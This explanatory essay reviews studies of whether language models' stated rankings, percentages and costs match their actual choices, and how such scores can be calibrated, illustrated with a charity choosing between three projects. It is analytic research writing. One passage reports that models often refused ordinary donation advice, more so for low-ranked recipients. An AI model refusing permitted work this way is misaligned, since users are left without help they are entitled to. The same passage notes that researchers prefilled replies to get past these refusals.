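The students had to choose one bet from each pair, and the treasurer's prompt similarly requires the model to score every project. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models are allowed to decline to choose. It compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking the model which of two values should generally take priority. The revealed ranking came from its choices between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Each chosen action counted in favour of the values that supported it.

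When the models had to pick a side both times, the match between the two rankings varied widely between models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The match improved markedly, with the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A likely reason is that forcing a model to choose between two values it treats alike adds an arbitrary win to the ranking, and removing such wins leaves the clearer priorities.

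Next, they allowed the same two answers in the dilemmas. The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models picked an action too rarely to base a ranking on their choices. The same model could therefore appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the prompt permitted. In the general questions, every model gave a neutral answer at least 48% of the time, and some almost always did. This may partly reflect training that discourages models from taking sides on moral questions. If so, they would be more willing to rank options such as a van and a website.

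Percentages fall between these two formats because a model can express near-indifference by writing 34/33/33, but no set of numbers that adds up to 100 can express "it depends on whether the charity needs deliveries or donors more". A model with that answer might also write 34/33/33, or it might settle on one assumption without mentioning it and write 50/30/20. If the projects are about equally good, the treasurer can pick any of them, but if the answer depends on the charity's goals, the treasurer should supply those first. In the study, Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "it depends". With a fixed total, both could have produced the same even split. The treasurer can avoid this ambiguity by letting the model reply that it can't rank the projects and explain what the ranking depends on.

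Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking into the prompt and instructing the model to follow it in the dilemmas. This made a few models slightly more consistent but many others less consistent, including the Claude models.

### Dividing $100,000

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that scores with a fixed total can match a model's other answers, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they asked five advanced models to compare every pair among 72 possible donation recipients and say which has the more positive impact on the world. They turned each model's answers into a ranking. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, in a single reply. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

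In new conversations, a simulated user who had won the lottery asked for advice. When the user was choosing between two recipients, the models' recommendations correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. In response to another prompt, the models divided $100,000 among the 36 recipients, a task similar to dividing 100 points among three projects. The amounts correlated with the rankings from pairs at 0.80 to 0.91.

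Those rank correlations are high, but if both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.80 still means that about one pair in five is in a different order, and 0.91 means about one in eight. Difficulty keeping a long list in order can't easily explain these differences, since the models sorted the same 36 names alphabetically with almost no errors.

The prompt also made agreement more likely because it asked for a different amount for each recipient, with more money for the more useful ones. That ruled out ties and defined what the order should mean, while the treasurer's prompt does neither. Slama and colleagues compared only the order of the amounts, so their results don't show that a recipient given $6,000 is rated twice as useful in the model's other answers as one given $3,000.

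The match was weaker for behaviour that had less to do with the original question. Asking a model where to donate is almost the same as asking which recipient does the most good. In another test, the user promised to donate prize money to a recipient if the model answered a reading question correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they ranked highly, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, preferences made no detectable difference, although this test could have missed small effects. Zhou and Ackerman found that a promise to fund a preferred outcome did not improve the models' writing.

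Refusals followed the rankings more closely. The models often declined to give donation advice, and all five declined more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. To get enough usable answers in the main tests, Slama and colleagues had to add an opening phrase to the models' replies or instruct the models to begin with one. In ordinary use, a model's preferences might therefore show up in whether it answers, as well as in its scores.

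### Stated weights and actual decisions

A treasurer who gets 50/30/20 may also want to know how the model weighed the risks, such as buying a van that nobody can drive. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of such trade-offs with their decisions. The models read patient descriptions and stated the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate conversations, they either decided whether the patient had the condition or deferred the decision.

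If $p$ is the probability of illness, diagnosing the illness has an expected penalty of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, where $c_{FP}$ is the penalty for a false alarm. Ruling it out has an expected penalty of $p\,c_{FN}$, where $c_{FN}$ is the penalty for missing an illness. Deferring always has a penalty of $c_{defer}$. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.3 for deferring. The decision with the lowest expected penalty is then to rule out the illness if $p$ is below 7.5%, to diagnose it if $p$ is above 70%, and to defer in between.

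Yamin and colleagues took each model's stated probabilities and searched for the costs that best explained its decisions. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the model's actual decision.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
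| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs were a poor guide to the decisions. Asking about a specific patient helped little, and the stated costs then matched 28.0% to 60.4% of decisions. The inferred costs did better, but they had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to match. Still, the results suggest that the stated probabilities contain information about the decisions that the stated costs lack. This held up when Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, which altered the typical inferred cost ratio by no more than 2.5%.

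The last column shows that including the probability the model had stated earlier in the prompt made its decisions more consistent, but also changed them and made the model more willing to commit to a diagnosis. So if the treasurer asks for percentages and then, in the same conversation, for a single choice, agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the model would have made that choice without the percentages.

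When the prompt specified the costs, the models' decisions usually shifted in the requested direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's decisions shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. So a treasurer who writes that new donors matter twice as much as deliveries can't assume the scores will reflect exactly that ratio.

Researchers can also infer prices from choices instead of asking for them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms with different features and prices, then fitted a statistical model to the choices. If a view raises a room's utility by 0.6 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.02, for example, the view is worth 0.6/0.02, or $30. The larger models' choices mostly gave economically sensible values, but the estimates varied widely when the researchers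 paraphrased the questions.

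## What the percentages can be calibrated against

A model's scores, prices and choices can be consistent with one another and still favour the wrong project. Calibration needs an outside standard, which the charity may never have. If the treasurer buys the van, the charity will find out how the van worked out, but not what the website or the bookkeeper would have achieved. Even if it knew all three results, it would still have to decide which mattered most to it.

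Researchers have compared models' numbers with known right answers, with probabilities that follow exactly from the facts in the prompt, with the share of people who prefer each option, and with how often the model itself picks each option. A model can match one of these standards without matching the others.

### A right answer

Most calibration studies use questions with one correct answer. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 this way. In their multiple-choice prompts, they asked for the probability that each option was correct and told the model to make the probabilities sum to 1, a format close to the treasurer's. They normalised replies that didn't sum to 1, so a reply of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 would count as 60% confidence in the first option, although a reader would see 90%.

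The models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but that average combines cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows how often three of the models were right and how confident they were on average.

| Model | School science | Reading comprehension | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% right, 92% stated | 93% right, 79% stated | 36% right, 86% stated |
| GPT-o3 | 98% right, 83% stated | 98% right, 76% stated | 97% right, 82% stated |
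| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% right, 95% stated | 99% right, 93% stated | 97% right, 98% stated |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles than on reading comprehension, although it got most of the puzzles wrong. (Only 86 puzzles remained after Michael and colleagues removed those that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.) Confidence tends to change less with difficulty than accuracy does, so people and models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The treasurer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard 9 points, because the size and direction of the error depend on how hard the question is for that model.

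Decision models do well on many questions of this kind. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 public datasets and found its probabilities over multiple-choice options well calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of decision models, tested Jev on picking the purpose of short user requests from five options. The expected calibration error was about 0.02 in both Portuguese and English, and the AUROC was about 0.9. In Portuguese, Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, rounded to two decimals, and 724 of them were right.

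But the results vary with the task. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Jev judged whether documents supported a claim, and its calibration error was 0.099. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities helped identify its wrong yes/no verdicts but helped less with finding errors in graded ratings, which are more like the treasurer's question.

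The audit also tested whether software can safely use calibrated scores to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a person. The target was for 95% of the answers it acted on to be right. The researchers chose Jev's cut-off score using English requests, then applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other languages and regional variants. It met the target in 8 of them. Part of the problem is sampling error, which arises even within one language. A cut-off that only just reached the target on a sample of checked answers missed it too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a rule that allowed for sampling error met it in all of them.

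Allowing for that error takes data. Under one of the audit's rules, a promise of 95% needs at least 58 checked answers above the cut-off, even if all of them are right, and a promise of 99% needs 298. A charity that funds one project a year will not collect 58 comparable decisions, so the treasurer would have to use evidence from other organisations or other kinds of question, which the experiment with languages suggests is risky.

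The information in the prompt also limits how often any model can be right, whatever cut-off or correction is applied. If the facts given leave the van with a 50% chance of being the best project and the others with less, no model can be right more than half the time on cases like it. Only more information, such as whether the charity has a driver, can raise that limit.

### An exact probability

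Researchers can use right answers to show that a group of scores is badly calibrated, but to show that a single score of 50 should have been 35, they use problems whose correct probability is known. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was close enough. They could calculate the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

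The five reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Some of that advantage may come from memory. In 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated check found strong signs that the model had used specific values from the life tables.

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 items whose prompts contain everything needed to work out the answer. For example, if a collection has 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, the chance that a randomly drawn object is a zor is 80%. Other items require Bayes' rule or several updates in a row. The 365 items come from only 92 problems, because Porcedda wrote the same problem in several ways, as a table, as prose or as a ratio.

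Jev answered each item in three formats. "Noul" is a yes/no question. "Choice" divides the probability between options, here "True" and "False". "Score" spreads it over ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true", and Porcedda used the average level as the probability. Porcedda ran each item ten times per format and averaged the answers.

| Jev's output | Average distance from the correct probability | Average difference between equivalent phrasings |
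|---|---|---|
| Choice | 23.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Noul | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Score | 11.4 points | 6.6 points |

Choice, the output most like percentages with a fixed total, was the least accurate and the most sensitive to phrasing. For comparison, always answering 50% would miss by 25 points on average if the correct probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Most of Choice's error came from overestimating "True", which Jev tended to give a very high figure once the correct probability reached about 50%.

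This seems to contradict the good calibration that Deußer and colleagues found for the same output. A likely explanation is that most questions in public datasets have a clear answer, so exaggerating the probability causes only a small error, such as giving 99% instead of 90%. On Porcedda's problems, the same tendency could turn 60% into 90%, which is a much larger error. Duan and colleagues saw this exaggeration in Jev, but not in the language models that reasoned before answering. A question with three reasonable options, like the charity's, is probably more similar to Porcedda's problems.

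Passing a test of this kind shows that a model can turn given facts into the right number, but it is little evidence that the model can supply the facts itself. The treasurer's prompt contains no count of charities that bought vans and did well, so the model would have to estimate everything that Porcedda's prompts provide.

### The spread of human preferences

For a matter of taste or priorities, the natural standard is the share of people who prefer each option. Models have been fairly good at estimating this for some time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that when GPT-4 wrote out the distribution of opinions in American social groups, its estimates were closer to real surveys than human annotators' guesses were (an average distance of 0.204 against 0.250). The paper warns against concluding much from this comparison, because people are known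 to be poor at predicting the opinions of those they disagree with politically.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to match a spread of preferences. The model reads two answers to the same request, A and B, and writes the probability that B is better, meaning the share of a population that would prefer B. Li and colleagues compared two ways of spending about 50,000 votes. One used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and taught the model to write the observed share. The other used 50,000 pairs with a single vote each and rewarded the model by

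$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where p is the probability the model writes and y is 1 if the voter preferred B and 0 otherwise.

It may seem odd that single votes can teach a model about shares, since no vote is ever 70% for B. The reason lies in the average reward. If a share q of the population prefers B, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 - (p - q)^2 - q(1 - q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the reward is highest when p equals q. If q = 0.7, the model gets an average reward of 0.79 for writing 0.7, 0.75 for writing 0.5, and 0.70 for writing 1, even though B is the majority's choice.

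Training on single votes for many pairs worked better than training on ten votes per pair. For the small model Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared distance from the voters' shares was 0.1255 when the untrained model wrote a probability, 0.0972 after training on ten votes per pair, and 0.0764 after training on single votes. The last figure means a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of that error is noise in the test shares, which also came from only ten votes per pair. This noise alone can add up to 0.025 to the mean squared distance. The trained model was also more consistent, favouring the same answer in 89% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, up from 73%.

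Li and colleagues, however, generated the votes with Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of collecting them from people. Gemini played a randomly chosen character each time, so the experiment shows that one model can learn the spread of another model's simulated opinions. The researchers also tested the trained Gemma model on 1,000 pairs, each judged by three human experts. It agreed with the majority in 73.2% of cases, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Because this test only checked which answer the model favored, it doesn't show whether 70% of real people would prefer an answer that the model scores at 70%.

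Predicting individuals is also a different task from predicting a population, and a prompt can improve one prediction while making the other worse. Suppose 50 of the charity's members want the van and 50 want the website. With one prompt, a model guesses correctly for 30 people in each group. It is right about 60 people, and because its errors cancel, it also predicts a 50/50 split. With a second prompt, it is right about all 50 van supporters and 20 of the website supporters, or 70 people in total, but it predicts that 80 want the van.

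Huang and Lee (2026) observed something similar in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. Three models predicted how 340 respondents to an American survey had answered two questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person, such as age and party. A formal prompt that listed these facts like a survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved its predicted distribution further from the real one. This shift was small and exceptional. Of the 17 clear changes in the distributions across all models and prompts, 15 were improvements. Huang and Lee collected one predicted answer per person and note that their conclusions do not extend to models that write out a distribution directly.

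Even scores that perfectly matched the members' votes would have limits as advice. If 70% of the members want the van because they wrongly think it is free to run, a score of 70 accurately reflects votes that are based on a mistake. The treasurer must also decide whose preferences count, because the members, the donors and the people the charity serves may split differently.

### The model's own choices

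The last standard can be applied to any question, including the charity's. The treasurer can compare 50/30/20 with how often the model chooses each option. A match would show that the percentages accurately describe the model's behaviour. In Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment, GPT-4o's percentages were far from its choice frequencies.

A model's scores can match how often it picks each option even when its picks are bad. A model that picks the worst project in 80 conversations out of 100 and gives it a score of 80 is perfectly calibrated against its choices, but the charity would do badly to follow its advice. A model can also give sound advice and fail the test. If the van has a 50% chance of being the best project, a model that gives it a score of 50 and always recommends it does both. The standard also changes with the temperature and the answer format, even when the projects stay the same.

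Researchers can also close the gap by training a model to choose in proportion to given probabilities. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, did this with 12 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a certain mean. One method taught the model the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other trained it on many numbers drawn from the distribution. To compare the methods, the researchers collected 1,000 answers to each test prompt.

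Both methods reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 kinds of distribution that the models had not been trained on. Some of the effect carried over to ordinary language, and most of the models gave a wider variety of answers when asked for a random city or animal. But their scores on arithmetic word problems generally fell, and several smaller models became worse at general tasks.

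Better sampling is useful for simulating a population or generating varied ideas, but it would make the treasurer's advice worse. If the van has a 50% chance of being the best project and the other two have 30% and 20%, a model that always names the van is right half the time. A model that names each project in proportion to its chance is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

### Repairing badly calibrated scores

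When researchers do have a standard, they can correct a model's scores afterwards. The usual tool is a curve g that turns each raw score into a better one and always rises, so that a higher raw score gives a higher corrected score. Applied to every option and then normalised, it can't change their order:

$$s_i > s_j \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{g(s_i)}{\sum_k g(s_k)} > \frac{g(s_j)}{\sum_k g(s_k)}$$

If the model's scores are too extreme in a consistent way, a formula can calibrate them. For example, taking the square root of each score and rescaling to sum to 100 turns 50/30/20 into about 42/32/26, with the van still first.

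Such a curve cannot correct a wrong order. Suppose that in many similar cases with scores of 50, 30 and 20, the first option turned out best 20% of the time, the second 50% and the third 30%. The ideal correction would be 20/50/30, but the curve cannot move the second option above the first. If the curve may be flat in places, the closest it can get is 35/35/30. Those figures are no longer exaggerated, but they don't show that the second option is most often the best.

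In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues corrected Gemma's token probabilities with a fitted temperature, which works like the curves above. The calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083, but the model still agreed with the majority of voters in 80.7% of pairs. Training on single votes gave a similar calibration error, 0.088, and raised agreement to 87.1%, because training can change which option the model puts first.

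One correction for all questions can also hide errors in some of them. The audit fitted a temperature to Laya, a decision model that anyone can download. This lowered one version's overall calibration error in Portuguese from 0.110 to 0.045, but the error on requests about dates and times was 0.312. The audit could not correct Jev this way because about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, and no temperature can recover differences lost to rounding.

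Porcedda's correction for Jev's Choice output looks like an exception to the rule about order. It assumes that Jev has an unstated third verdict, "uncertain", and that Choice drops it and divides the rest between "True" and "False". If μ is the probability of "True" before this happens, Choice reports

$$f(\mu) = \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu^{0.530}(1 - \mu)^{1.011}}$$

where the exponents come from fitting Choice's answers to the Score answers. A μ of 0.40 leaves 0.37 for "uncertain" and 0.23 for "False", and Choice reports 0.40/0.63, or 63%. Running the formula backwards turns 63% into 40%, so "False" rises from 37% to 60% and overtakes "True".

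The order changes because Porcedda corrects only the score for "True" and gives the remainder to "False". Applying the same curve to both scores would turn 37% into about 24% and keep "True" ahead. A correction that treats the options differently can reverse their order, but it requires knowing in advance which option the model favours. Past questions can show this for "True" and "False", which keep their meanings from one question to the next, but a van may never appear on the treasurer's list again.

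The correction cut Choice's average miss from 23.6 to 12.0 points, although Porcedda fitted and tested it on the same problems. Porcedda cautions that the formula describes Jev's outputs and doesn't prove that a third verdict exists inside the model. The correction can still change a decision. An invented example in the paper assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong decision and 45 to asking a person. Correcting 63% to 40% changes the action with the lowest expected loss from treating a statement as true to treating it as false.

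Training can make calibration worse. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report that training GPT-4 to be an assistant raised the calibration error of its answer probabilities from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of a multiple-choice test. Assistant training rewards answers that people like, and people may like confident ones. Wang and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, improved calibration by basing the reward on the stated number itself. Both methods need a known answer or a vote for every training question, so they can teach a model to predict which project voters would choose for the charity, but not to judge which project the charity ought to fund.
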